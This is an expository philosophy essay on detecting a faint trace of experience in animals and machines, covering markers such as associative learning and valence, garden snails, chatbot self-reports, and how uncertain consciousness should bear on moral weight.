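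Researchers could calibrate the index for a trace of experience by sending a pulse just before waking people from N2, then comparing the index between those who report complete unconsciousness and those who report a bare sense of presence. A difference would be evidence that the two groups' brains were in different states before waking, and that the reports of presence weren't just a product of waking up or of the question. If there were no difference, either the two groups had the same amount of experience or the index is too coarse to detect a trace.

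## What evidence could reveal a trace of experience in an animal or a machine?

Researchers can wake a person and ask what they were experiencing, but they can't ask a snail, so they have to look for markers, behaviours or neural features that make it more probable that a creature has experience. How much they learn from a marker depends on how much more common it is among creatures with experience than among those without.

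Suppose we think there is a 20 per cent chance that a species has a trace of experience, and no chance that it has more. Suppose also that a marker occurs in 30 per cent of species with a trace and in 28 per cent of species with no experience. Out of 1,000 species like this one, 200 would have a trace, and 60 of those would show the marker. The other 800 would have no experience, but 224 of them would show the marker. So if we find the marker, the probability of a trace is 60 out of 284, or about 21 per cent. If we look for it and don't find it, the probability falls to 19.6 per cent.

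More markers of the same strength would raise the probability only slowly. We would need about twenty, all present and independent of one another, to bring it to 50 per cent. Independent markers are hard to find because animals with larger nervous systems tend to have better memories, sharper senses and more flexible behaviour.

A marker can also be good evidence of rich experience but useless for detecting a trace. Suppose we give a species an 80 per cent chance of having no experience, 15 per cent of having a trace and 5 per cent of having rich experience. Suppose also that 90 per cent of species with rich experience show the marker. Finding it raises the probability of some experience from 20 to 29 per cent, but the whole increase comes from rich experience. The probability of a trace falls slightly, to 14 per cent.

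I made up these rates for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones.

To measure these rates, we would need one group of species that definitely have a trace of experience and another that definitely have none, and we can't identify either group yet. The rates therefore have to come from a theory. If a theory put the rate among species with a trace at 60 per cent instead of 30, observing the same animal would raise the original 20 per cent probability to 35 per cent instead of 21.

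### Why markers depend on theories

Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, explains why it is hard to apply a theory based on research on people to other animals. Human reports are good evidence that a healthy human brain with a complete global workspace is enough for experience, but no other animal has such a brain. More animals would meet a less demanding condition, but the human evidence for it would have to come from people who can't report their experiences, such as those with severe brain damage. Birch calls this the dilemma of demandingness. The dilemma is presumably worst for a trace of experience, which should need the least demanding condition.

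Michael Tye has tried to do without a theory of experience. He thinks that if an animal behaves as people do when they are in pain, we may infer that it is in pain too, unless we have reason to think something else causes the behaviour. Birch replies that we need a theory to know what would count as such a reason. In people, pain often leads to learned avoidance. But the worm *C. elegans* can also learn to avoid a noxious stimulus, and so can a rat's spinal cord when it has no connection to the brain. To decide whether a worm or a spinal cord is too different from a person for the inference to work, we need some idea of what experience requires.

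### Unlimited associative learning

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka think the best marker of experience is unlimited associative learning. An animal with this ability can learn about combinations of features, link events separated in time, build one association on another, and revise what it has learned when something good turns bad. "Unlimited" means that the animal could learn far more associations than it ever will. If it can distinguish 20 features and treat any combination as a separate cue, it has more than a million possible cues.

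Many complex abilities have no obvious link to experience, but Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that unlimited associative learning does. They list features that researchers from rival schools associate with experience, including attention, evaluation, binding features into wholes, holding information over time and distinguishing oneself from the world. They argue that an animal needs all of these for this kind of learning, so they treat the learning as a sign that all of them are present. They don't claim that experience consists of learning, so an animal can have experience while learning nothing.

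Ginsburg and Jablonka credit most vertebrates, some arthropods such as bees, and cephalopods such as octopuses with unlimited associative learning. Jellyfish, anemones and nematodes seem to lack it. But since Ginsburg and Jablonka offer this ability as a sign that experience is present, an animal that lacks it might still have experience. A creature with a trace of experience might have only some of the capacities that make up the ability, and it would then fail the test along with creatures that feel nothing.

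### A central model for action

When an animal turns its head, everything in its view shifts. The animal has to tell this shift apart from one caused by something else moving. Merker thinks brains do this with a model of the body and its surroundings. The model is central to his theory, and he locates it in the midbrain, well below the cortex. Such a model might be a sign of experience, and not just of complexity, because it represents the world from the animal's position, and experience seems to involve a point of view.

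Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argue that a region of the insect brain called the central complex does the same job, so insects would pass. The worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, is a harder case. It sweeps its head from side to side to find out where a smell is stronger, and a handful of neurons keep track of the sweeping. If this tracking counts as a model, the worm passes too. Otherwise, supporters of the theory have to explain how elaborate a model must be.

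The human evidence is also weak. Merker relied on children born without most of their cortex, whose carers said they recognized people and responded with apparent emotion. Birch notes that these children have varying amounts of cortex left, which might explain their behaviour. He also points out that people with blindsight have an intact midbrain yet seem to lack conscious vision, though this objection is weaker if Phillips is right that they have some. In another study, scans of people coming round from anaesthesia showed activity in the midbrain but also in the cortex. The researchers judged people to be conscious when they opened their eyes on command, which someone might do without feeling anything.

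### Valence

An experience has valence if it feels good or bad. In *The Origins of Consciousness or the War of the Five Dimensions*, Veit (2022) argues that the earliest experiences had valence and almost nothing else. He starts with the five dimensions of animal consciousness that Birch, Schnell and Clayton distinguish, and asks which the first experiences could have lacked.

Veit thinks the earliest experience could have lacked unity over time, because it might have come and gone before it became continuous. Unity at a single moment matters only when an animal has several experiences to unite. A sense of self seems unnecessary too, since even bacteria keep track of what is inside and outside them, presumably without feeling anything. This leaves sensory experience and evaluation. Veit chooses evaluation because a bare feeling of good or bad could guide an animal to carry on while it felt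 good and change course when it felt bad. Richer senses would then have evolved to help it make finer evaluations. If he is right, a trace of experience would be more like vague comfort or discomfort than a dim patch of colour.

Veit finds support in studies by Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery, who asked people without philosophical training about a simple robot. People had little trouble crediting it with mere sensory discrimination but resisted crediting it with states that feel good or bad. This is slight evidence for Veit's view, because it concerns how people use words, not which kind of experience evolved first.

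The larger difficulty with treating evaluation as evidence of experience is that evaluation occurs in all forms of life, as Godfrey-Smith (2017) points out in *Animal Evolution and Subjective Experience*. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison. Veit doesn't think bacteria have experience, and argues that if experience came automatically with being alive, we couldn't explain what it was for or how natural selection refined it. In a companion paper, he proposes that the function of experience is to help animals deal with "pathological complexity", the difficulty of computing the best trade-offs between competing actions over a lifetime. Animals that face harder trade-offs would have more use for a common currency of good and bad feelings. But trade-offs get harder by degrees, and it isn't obvious why an animal couldn't handle them with a currency it didn't feel.

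In a related objection, the philosopher Christian de Weerd argued in 2025 that experiments on people can separate conscious from unconscious processing, whereas evolutionary reasoning offers no tools for doing so. Veit replies in *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness* that evolutionary biologists can use human evidence too, as they do when studying the eye. He adds that this evidence becomes less reliable for animals more distantly related to us. Both points seem right, but neither helps much with the simplest animals. Facts about how animals lived 540 million years ago might show that evaluation had become more useful, but not that it had begun to feel like something.

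### Perception that experience makes easier

Birch's own proposal assumes less than these theories do. His facilitation hypothesis is that people find a group of cognitive tasks easier when they perceive something consciously than when they perceive it unconsciously. He calls the approach "theory-light" because supporters of most theories could accept the hypothesis and still disagree about what experience is.

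One task in the group is trace conditioning, in which a person hears a tone and, a second later, feels a puff of air on the eye. In experiments by Robert Clark and Larry Squire, people learned to expect the puff only if they were aware of how the two were related in time. Distracted people could still learn when the tone and the puff overlapped, though other researchers dispute this finding. Another task is rapid reversal learning. Eoin Travers and colleagues showed people arrowheads that predicted where a target would appear, then reversed the relationship. People who saw the arrowheads unmasked adapted within 100 trials, but those who saw them masked did not. Birch also suggests learning to link stimuli from different senses, such as a smell and a sound, though he considers the evidence inconclusive.

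Even if bees can do all three, a critic could say they do so without experience, so Birch wants researchers to try masking the stimuli. If the mask removed all three abilities together but left simpler kinds of learning intact, the bees would show the same pattern as people. That would be evidence both that the mask had made the bees' perception unconscious and that the three abilities depend on conscious perception.

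This test has an advantage over the others because a bee has the same brain with and without the mask, so the complexity of its brain can't explain the difference. The mask might simply weaken the signal, and harder tasks might need a stronger one, but that wouldn't as easily explain why several unrelated abilities disappeared at the same point while others survived.

The test is much less suited to finding a trace. People who say they are unaware of a masked arrowhead may still experience it faintly, so the human experiments may compare clear experience with faint experience rather than with no experience. An animal that never had more than a trace might then perform like a person looking at masked arrowheads, and so would an animal with no experience. Birch doesn't claim that the three abilities are necessary for experience, so failing the test wouldn't show that an animal feels nothing.

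### From single cells to worms

Godfrey-Smith thinks experience arises from a cluster of features that evolved at different times, so he doesn't rely on any one ability as evidence. These features include a point of view, a way of handling sensations caused by the animal's own actions, and large-scale patterns of neural activity that the senses can alter.

Single cells have part of the cluster. All known cells sense their surroundings and respond in ways that help keep them alive, and some also have a simple memory or combine different cues. Biologists call these capacities minimal cognition. Godfrey-Smith accepts that they give even a bacterium a thin kind of point of view.

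Nervous systems gave animals these capacities again on a much larger scale. *Hydra* has neurons that produce their own rhythms rather than just relaying signals from the senses to the muscles. But its senses are simple, and each of its four nerve nets has a separate task. Jellyfish have better senses and swim actively, so their behaviour is more integrated. Researchers haven't found circuits in either animal for handling sensations caused by its own actions, though Godfrey-Smith thinks they may yet find some in jellyfish.

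*C. elegans* has such circuits. It is a bilaterian, an animal with a left and a right side, like insects, snails and people. Harris Kaplan and Manuel Zimmer have also described patterns of activity that spread across the brains of worms and other bilaterians and change with what the animal is doing. Events inside and outside the body can alter these patterns at many points, so a single pattern can reflect what the animal is touching, what it is doing and the state of its body. Godfrey-Smith sees a resemblance between these patterns and the broad profile of human experience. In the Cambrian period, when animals began to hunt one another and evolved good eyes, the patterns came to carry richer information about distant objects.

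Godfrey-Smith's cluster involves more than complexity. The biologist Gáspár Jékely has described a "chemical brain", in which cells influence one another by releasing many different molecules instead of through direct connections. It could be very complex, but it would be slow and would probably have less coherent large-scale rhythms. Godfrey-Smith would therefore expect it to differ from a nervous system in ways that matter for experience.

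We can still easily imagine all of this happening in a worm that feels nothing. Godfrey-Smith finds it hard not to think of a creature with these features as something like an experiencing being. But he doesn't put much weight on this intuition, and he presents much of his story as an account of how experience could have evolved.

Godfrey-Smith also answers the argument that a simple animal might do everything unconsciously, since people can do many things that way, including guiding their hands and learning simple associations. He points out that the people in these experiments are always conscious of something. Each activity may be able to go on without experience while the person is conscious of something else, but it doesn't follow that all of them could at once. This removes a reason for denying that worms have experience, but isn't evidence that they do.

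### Why bacteria needn't have tiny scraps

Godfrey-Smith denies that bacteria must have a tiny amount of experience if experience evolved gradually from capacities they share. A bacterium has some of the ingredients of experience, but that doesn't give it a small amount of experience, just as a bag of flour is not a small amount of cake. He contrasts his view with integrated information theory, on which a system with a tiny Φ can have a tiny amount of experience.

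For the same reason, he doesn't think we can rank organisms from less to more conscious. He wouldn't give a jellyfish a score of 0.2 and a worm 0.6, or place flowering plants above sponges and below anemones. Each organism has its own collection of relevant features. Animal evolution also branches, and the jellyfish line has been evolving for as long as ours since the two split, so a living jellyfish is not an early stage on the way to a person.

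Features that occur together in people may occur separately in other animals. Godfrey-Smith treats the ability to learn from the consequences of one's own actions as a possible sign of rich evaluation. Researchers haven't shown this ability in some spiders that have complex behaviour and sophisticated senses, whereas slugs and snails can do some learning of this kind but have much simpler eyes. He is cautious about the comparison because it is hard to prove that a species can't learn something. If he is right, though, one animal might have a trace of sensory experience without valence and another might have the reverse, and a test designed for one could miss the other.

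### The garden snail

Schwitzgebel (2020) examines the garden snail in detail in *Is There Something It's Like to Be a Garden Snail?* The snail has about 60,000 neurons in its central nervous system, roughly 200 times as many as *C. elegans* and a quarter as many as a fruit fly. The eyes at the tips of its upper tentacles can distinguish light from dark but not shapes. It finds its way mostly by smell and touch.

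In one experiment, researchers taught snails to associate the smell of apple with the smell of pear, then paired the smell of pear with the taste of carrot, which snails like. The snails later responded to apple as if it signalled food, although they had never encountered apple and carrot together. A land slug, *Limax maximus*, can learn to avoid a mixture of two odours and still approach either one alone. Garden snails court for hours, shooting chalky darts into each other, and their choice between food and sex depends on how hungry they are.

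| Criterion | What snails and slugs can do | What we would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited associative learning | Learn some combinations of odours and build one association on another | Evidence that they can learn a very wide range of combinations |
| Central model for action | Right themselves, climb out of puddles and return to a home range | Evidence that a single model of body and surroundings guides all this |
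| Valence | Avoid a food linked with something noxious, sometimes after one trial | A way to tell felt evaluation from unfelt |
| Birch's facilitated abilities | Combine information from more than one sense | Tests of the whole group of abilities with and without masking |
| Godfrey-Smith's cluster | Act as a unit, with fairly simple senses | Agreement on how much of the cluster is enough |

The best evidence concerns valence and comes from *Aplysia*, a genus of sea slugs. Terry Walters and colleagues gave *Aplysia* electric shocks together with the smell of shrimp. Afterwards, the smell alone made the slugs freeze and stop feeding, and the smell with a light touch made them respond defensively and try to escape. Veit takes this lasting change in many kinds of behaviour as evidence of something like fear, and thinks slugs may have evaluative experience with little or no sensory experience.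 Walters is more cautious about attributing experience to them.

Schwitzgebel considers three answers to whether snails have experience. They are "yes", "no" and "*gong*", his term for refusing to answer yes or no. "Yes" is attractive because a snail explores its surroundings, remembers things and regulates itself. A comparison with the human gut favors "no". The gut has about half a billion neurons, over 8,000 times as many as the snail's central nervous system, and can go on working when cut off from the brain, yet few people think it feels anything on its own. "Gong" would be right if the snail were a borderline case, or if the word "conscious" were too confused to apply to it. He also mentions that a snail might have several separate streams of experience, perhaps one for each main cluster of neurons or one for each tentacle.

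He doesn't think current theories can settle the matter, because they all depend on assumptions about how widespread experience is. Most people reject panpsychism because they are sure protons have no experience, and they reject very restrictive theories because they are sure dogs do. Neither conviction comes from a theory or extends to snails. Suppose one person is 99 per cent sure that snails have at least a trace of experience and another is only 1 per cent sure. If both accept that the chance of finding the marker is 30 per cent if snails have experience and 28 per cent if they don't, finding it will raise the first person's confidence to 99.07 per cent and the second's to 1.07 per cent.

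### How close must the match be?

People who agree on a theory of consciousness may still disagree about whether snails are conscious. Shevlin (2021), in *Non‐human consciousness and the specificity problem*, observes that most scientific theories describe human architecture, which no animal or machine is likely to share exactly. The specificity problem is the question of how closely another system must match that architecture to count as conscious.

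In discussing global workspace theory, Birch, following Carruthers, asks how many of the systems that receive information from the human workspace, such as those for speech and planning, we could remove before experience disappeared. If all of them are necessary, no other animal has experience, but if any kind of broadcasting is enough, very simple robots have it.

Suppose there are ten such systems. There are 1,023 possible combinations of one or more of them, but healthy adults all have the complete set. People with brain damage provide examples of a few other combinations, but those who have lost the most usually can't tell us what they experience. We therefore have almost no human evidence about creatures with only three of the ten systems, which may include snails.

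Shevlin proposes modifying Birch's approach so that detailed theories and theory-light tests correct each other. If bees passed the masking tests, workspace theorists would have a reason to drop any requirement of their theory that bees don't meet. They could then apply the looser theory to the next animal. This seems a sensible way to make progress with animals like bees. But each step depends on finding an animal that passes a test, and a creature with only a trace of experience may not pass any.

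There may also be no correct answer. In a paper on materialism, Birch argues that one common form of the view leads to a conclusion like Papineau's, that nothing determines which of several properties "phenomenal consciousness" refers to. These properties are distributed very differently among other animals. If Birch is right, nothing determines how closely a snail's brain has to match ours for the snail to be conscious.

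### Artificial systems

Engineers could build workspaces unlike any animal's. On Dehaene's version of global workspace theory, information in the human brain usually either "ignites", becoming available to all the relevant processes at once, or stays local. Schwitzgebel, in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, sees no reason why a machine would have to work this way. A robot might send information about walking to one group of processes and information about speech to another, with few connections between them. Some information might reach only half of the robot's processes.

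He thinks such a half-ignition could be a borderline case of experience if workspace theory is true. A theorist who thought that any broadcasting was enough would call it a trace. More data about the robot wouldn't settle the disagreement, because engineers could record exactly which processes received the information and when, and still have to decide what the theory required. Researchers studying a snail can at least hope that a better map of its nervous system will help.

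Behaviour is a poorer guide to experience in machines than in animals. An animal that guards a wound hasn't learned to do so from human descriptions of pain. But a chatbot based on a large language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about feelings, so it could describe sadness convincingly whether or not it felt anything. If 95 per cent of chatbots with experience would produce such descriptions, and so would 95 per cent of those without, the descriptions don't change the probability of experience at all. Birch calls this the gaming problem, because a system can meet our criteria by reproducing the behaviour they are based on, even if nobody intends to deceive. A chatbot's denial that it has feelings is no more informative, because developers can train it to give one.

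Imitation of human speech is especially misleading evidence about a trace of experience. A chatbot that talks like a person describes rich human experiences, such as grief or the taste of coffee. Any trace of experience it had would probably be nothing like these, so its words would be a bad guide to that trace. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner have suggested keeping information about consciousness from an AI system during development, to see whether it comes up with the idea by itself. This would be difficult, because people mention feelings in almost everything they write. The test would also work only for a system that could reflect on its experience and put it into words, and one with only a trace would probably have very little to report.

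## How should a possible trace of experience count morally?

People who can't find out whether a snail feels anything still have to decide whether to pour salt on it. Their decision depends partly on whether any experience at all is enough to give a creature moral standing, meaning that the creature matters for its own sake and not just because someone else cares about it. It also depends on how much a creature with only a trace of experience would matter compared with a dog or a person.

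In a report for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, updated in 2018, Muehlhauser separates whether a creature has moral standing from how much its welfare counts, which he calls moral weight. Suppose the same money could greatly improve the lives of 10,000 trout, 1,000 pigs or 100 people. Even if we agreed that they all have moral standing, we couldn't choose without knowing their moral weights. He thinks that fish are more likely than not to be conscious and that insects are unlikely to be, but he calls his probabilities "made-up" and isn't sure how anyone should act on them.

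### Does any experience give a creature standing?

*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) contrasts the view that any conscious experience earns moral consideration with sentientism, which holds that only experiences that feel good or bad do. The difference rarely matters for dogs or pigs, since they presumably feel hunger and pain if they feel anything. It matters a lot for a trace of experience, which might have hardly any features.

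In *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, Birch (2022) discusses Lee's example of an animal that experiences only a slight brightness. Ginsburg and Jablonka once speculated that the earliest experiences were something like white noise. Birch thinks neither experience would plausibly give an animal's interests more priority than those of a similar animal that felt nothing. Muehlhauser likewise says he might have no moral concern for a creature whose experiences were never good or bad.

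Chalmers has an example that points the other way. He imagines a "Vulcan" who consciously sees, thinks and remembers but never feels good or bad. It still seems wrong to destroy the Vulcan for no reason. Birch reconciles the two intuitions by proposing that a being's moral standing depends on whether its interests register in its experience. The Vulcan can consciously adopt a plan and notice that the plan has failed. An animal that can't reflect in this way needs good or bad feelings for its interests to register, and experiencing only a slight brightness doesn't provide them.

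If this is right, a trace of experience might make no moral difference. If a creature's only experience was like white noise, stepping on it would be no worse than stepping on a similar creature with no experience. But if Veit is correct that the earliest experiences were of vague comfort or discomfort, a creature with a trace of experience could be harmed in a way that it felt.

For artificial systems, *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* recommends asking about valence, on the grounds that questions about consciousness are intractable. Sentientists could then set aside a system that had nothing like good or bad states, whether or not it was conscious. It would be harder to show that a system did have moral standing, because a machine might represent value unconsciously. People seem able to do this. Birch cites experiments in which larger sums of money motivated people more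 than smaller ones even when the images of the money were subliminal.

### Full standing or a small share

Some philosophers think that consciousness gives a being moral standing that doesn't come in degrees. *Consciousness Ain't All That* (Levy, 2024) discusses Uriah Kriegel, Charles Siewert and Diane O'Leary, who think that conscious beings deserve a special kind of respect. On this view, each of us has a stream of experience that belongs to nobody else, so others may not sacrifice us just to produce more good overall.

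Levy objects that mice almost certainly have experience too. Farmers would then be wrong to set traps around a grain silo, even if only a few mice died and many people depended on the grain. Even more strangely, if one anemone had a trace of experience and another had none, we could sacrifice the second for a small benefit but not the first, although they were almost identical.

If moral standing grows with the richness of experience, a creature with only a trace of experience would have only a little standing. Levy doubts that richness can explain why people matter more than mice, because human experience may not be the richest. Mantis shrimps, for example, have 12 to 16 kinds of light-sensitive cell for colour vision, whereas people have three. The view would also imply that people with duller experiences matter less than other people, which Levy wants to avoid.

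These are good objections to ranking mice and people by richness, but they don't show that a trace should have much weight. Still, they show that we should be careful about what we call minimal. An animal that could feel only severe pain would have very simple experiences, yet its suffering might matter a great deal. A very low weight seems justified only if the feeling is faint as well as simple.

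Levy thinks experience may contribute relatively little to moral standing. Kriegel imagines God offering us a life of great achievement in exchange for all our experience, and says that accepting would be as bad for him as being destroyed and replaced by a duplicate. Levy replies that the Greeks of Homer's time, who prized glory above life, might have accepted the offer for their own sakes, so Kriegel's intuition may be culturally specific. He also argues that experience is no more private or irreplaceable than access consciousness, the availability of information to many processes in the mind. Kammerer argues in *Ethics without sentience* that if materialism is true, experience probably has no special moral significance.

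Levy thinks we could learn more about how to treat an animal from what its mind can do than from whether it has a trace of experience. An anemone would presumably have very little moral standing, since it has so little cognition. But Levy accepts that pain is bad largely because of how it feels, so even a faint pain should count for something. Muehlhauser gives experience a larger role. If a fish isn't conscious, he isn't sure he cares whether it gets what it wants, any more than he cares whether a chess computer wins.

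### A billion animals

Suppose one adult human has a moral weight of 1. There is a 1 per cent chance that the animals of species A have a weight of 0.001 each; otherwise they have none. The animals of species B certainly have a weight of 0.00001 each. If there are a billion animals in each species, the two species have the same expected total weight.

- **Species A:** 1,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10,000
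- **Species B:** 1,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10,000

Someone who maximizes expected value would treat the two species alike, but other approaches treat them differently. The animals in species A are similar to one another, so presumably either all of them have experience or none do. That would make the total for species A either a million or zero, while the total for species B is certain to be 10,000.

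| Approach | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply probability by weight | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Ignore probabilities below 2 per cent | 0 | 10,000 |
| Assume that whatever might matter does | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Ignore weights below 0.0001, however many animals there are | 10,000 | 0 |
| Give any creature with experience a weight of 1 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The last row assumes that the weights in the example stand for traces of experience. Kriegel might reject even that row, because he doesn't think we may add up conscious beings and trade them off against one another.

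Few people would ignore a 1 per cent chance of serious harm. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) considers an argument with three steps, each with a 25 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all three are right is less than 2 per cent, but the paper calls even a 2 per cent chance that AI systems have moral standing non-negligible.

Much smaller probabilities are more tempting to ignore. In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) considers what would follow if microbes had an extremely small chance of being sentient. Suppose each microbe has a one-in-a-billion chance of having a moral weight one billionth of a person's. A population of 10²¹ microbes would then have the same expected weight as a thousand people, and a large enough population would outweigh all of humanity. Sebo calls this "Pascal's bugging", after Eliezer Yudkowsky's story of a mugger who asks for money and promises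 ever larger returns until the possible gain outweighs the victim's doubts.

We could avoid this result by ignoring probabilities below some cut-off, but any cut-off seems arbitrary, and we would treat species just above and just below it very differently. A cut-off also wouldn't change the result for species B, whose weight is tiny but certain. If insects definitely had a trace of suffering, for example, we would still have to take their numbers into account.

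### Would insects dominate every decision?

There are about 10¹⁹ insects. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, suppose that each has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, and that moral concern should be proportional to this capacity. The insects would then count together as much as 10¹³ people, over a thousand times the human population, and their welfare might be our highest priority. Many people would find this absurd and reject one of the assumptions.

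Sebo accepts a similar result in theory. If ants would have more total pleasure than humans, utilitarianism implies that we should create the ants rather than the humans, other things being equal. He calls this the rebugnant conclusion, after Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" that a big enough population of barely happy people is better than a smaller, very happy one. To avoid it, utilitarians could deny that only pleasure and pain matter, that the total is what counts, or that we must always do the most good. Sebo would rather accept the conclusion. He points out that self-interest and insensitivity to large numbers would make the conclusion seem wrong to us even if it were right.

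Sebo thinks utilitarians may still have practical reasons to put people first for now. We know much more about how to help large animals than how to help insects, and humanity's survival could affect how many beings live well in the distant future. He also recommends that utilitarians respect rights and relationships in everyday decisions, because doing so tends to promote welfare. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that these reasons depend on circumstances and don't clearly settle whether to save a neighbour or a colony of ten million ants from a runaway trolley. The two philosophers don't say whether we should accept the radical conclusion or reject the principles that lead to it.

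We also don't know whether an insect's life contains more pleasure than pain. Many insects die very young, so their lives might be bad overall. Even if insects together had enormous moral weight, we wouldn't know whether to want more or fewer of them, though we would have a reason to choose less painful ways of killing pests.

The result also depends heavily on the figure of one millionth. If each insect counted for 10⁻¹² of a person instead, all insects together would count as much as ten million people, or about 0.1 per cent of humanity. Nobody can measure such small amounts of experience, and philosophers dispute whether the idea of them makes sense. The calculation therefore gives us little reason to believe either that insects outweigh people or that they don't.

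### Proportionate precautions

In his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch proposes a way to make decisions without calculating totals. As Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong describe it, he calls an animal or machine a "sentience candidate" if there is evidence of a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if the evidence is rich enough to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. Anyone whose decisions might cause a candidate to suffer should then consider which precautions are proportionate. Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens to judge proportionality.

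He counts all adult vertebrates and adult insects as candidates. Snails, spiders and nematodes are only "investigation priorities", animals that scientists should study further. Most creatures with only a trace of experience would probably not qualify, because we have so little evidence about them. This is reasonable in one way, since we can't protect an anemone's welfare if we have no idea what feels bad to it. But as Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out, some of the animals that need more study may be just as sentient as the candidates.

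The usual argument for precaution is that ignoring a being that can suffer does more harm than protecting one that can't. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) applies this to AI systems, where even a small probability of consciousness could matter if there were billions of them. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that guarding against one kind of harm can mean neglecting another. A fishing ban might protect fish from pain, but it would also restrict people's freedom and perhaps take away their livelihoods. They add that Birch leaves the crucial question of what is "proportionate" to panels of humans, who will probably favour humans.

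That is a serious problem when the stakes are high on both sides, but less so when a precaution takes almost no effort. A gardener who wants to get rid of a snail can kill it quickly instead of using salt, and even a small chance of faint suffering may be reason enough to do so.

### Weighing a borderline case

In a borderline case, there is no hidden fact about whether an animal has experience, so the case differs from a 50 per cent chance of experience. Nor does it necessarily involve a small amount of experience. On the form of materialism that Birch discusses, nothing settles whether "phenomenal consciousness" refers to a property of mammalian brains or to a functional property that birds share. An injured bird might suffer as much as a dog if the term refers to the functional property, but it feels nothing if the term refers to the mammalian one, so it would be wrong on either reading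 to say that the bird suffers slightly.

Dung's *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* defends sentience against the argument that sentience can't matter morally if it is indeterminate. Birch looks for rules that would let us act even if there were no fact about what we owe an animal. Suppose a rescuer can save either one definitely conscious animal or ten borderline ones from similar injuries.

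| Rule | What the rescuer should do |
|---|---|
| Permissive: treat borderline animals as conscious or not, but be consistent | Save either, then treat later cases the same way |
| Equal treatment: treat borderline animals as conscious | Save the ten |
| Strict priority: put definitely conscious animals first | Save the one, even if there are a million borderline animals |
| Extra weight: count definitely conscious animals more | Save the ten if the one counts five times as much, but save the one if it counts twenty times as much |

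Birch finds problems with all four. Under the permissive rule, one arbitrary choice could determine how a person treats birds, fish and octopuses from then on. Equal treatment ignores the idea that a definite duty should come before an indefinite one. Strict priority and extra weight favour animals whose brains resemble ours. Birch imagines birds that develop human-level intelligence and base their concept of consciousness on their own experiences. They could use the same two rules to put their interests ahead of ours.

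Birch thinks strict priority or extra weight might still work if there were only a few borderline cases between conscious and non-conscious animals. Schwitzgebel argues there are likely to be some such cases, but leaves their moral status open. Extra weight seems better than strict priority, because under strict priority a mouse's slight discomfort would matter more than anything we did to any number of borderline snails. But we have no basis for deciding how much extra weight the mouse should get, so two people could treat snails very differently without either being wrong about the facts.
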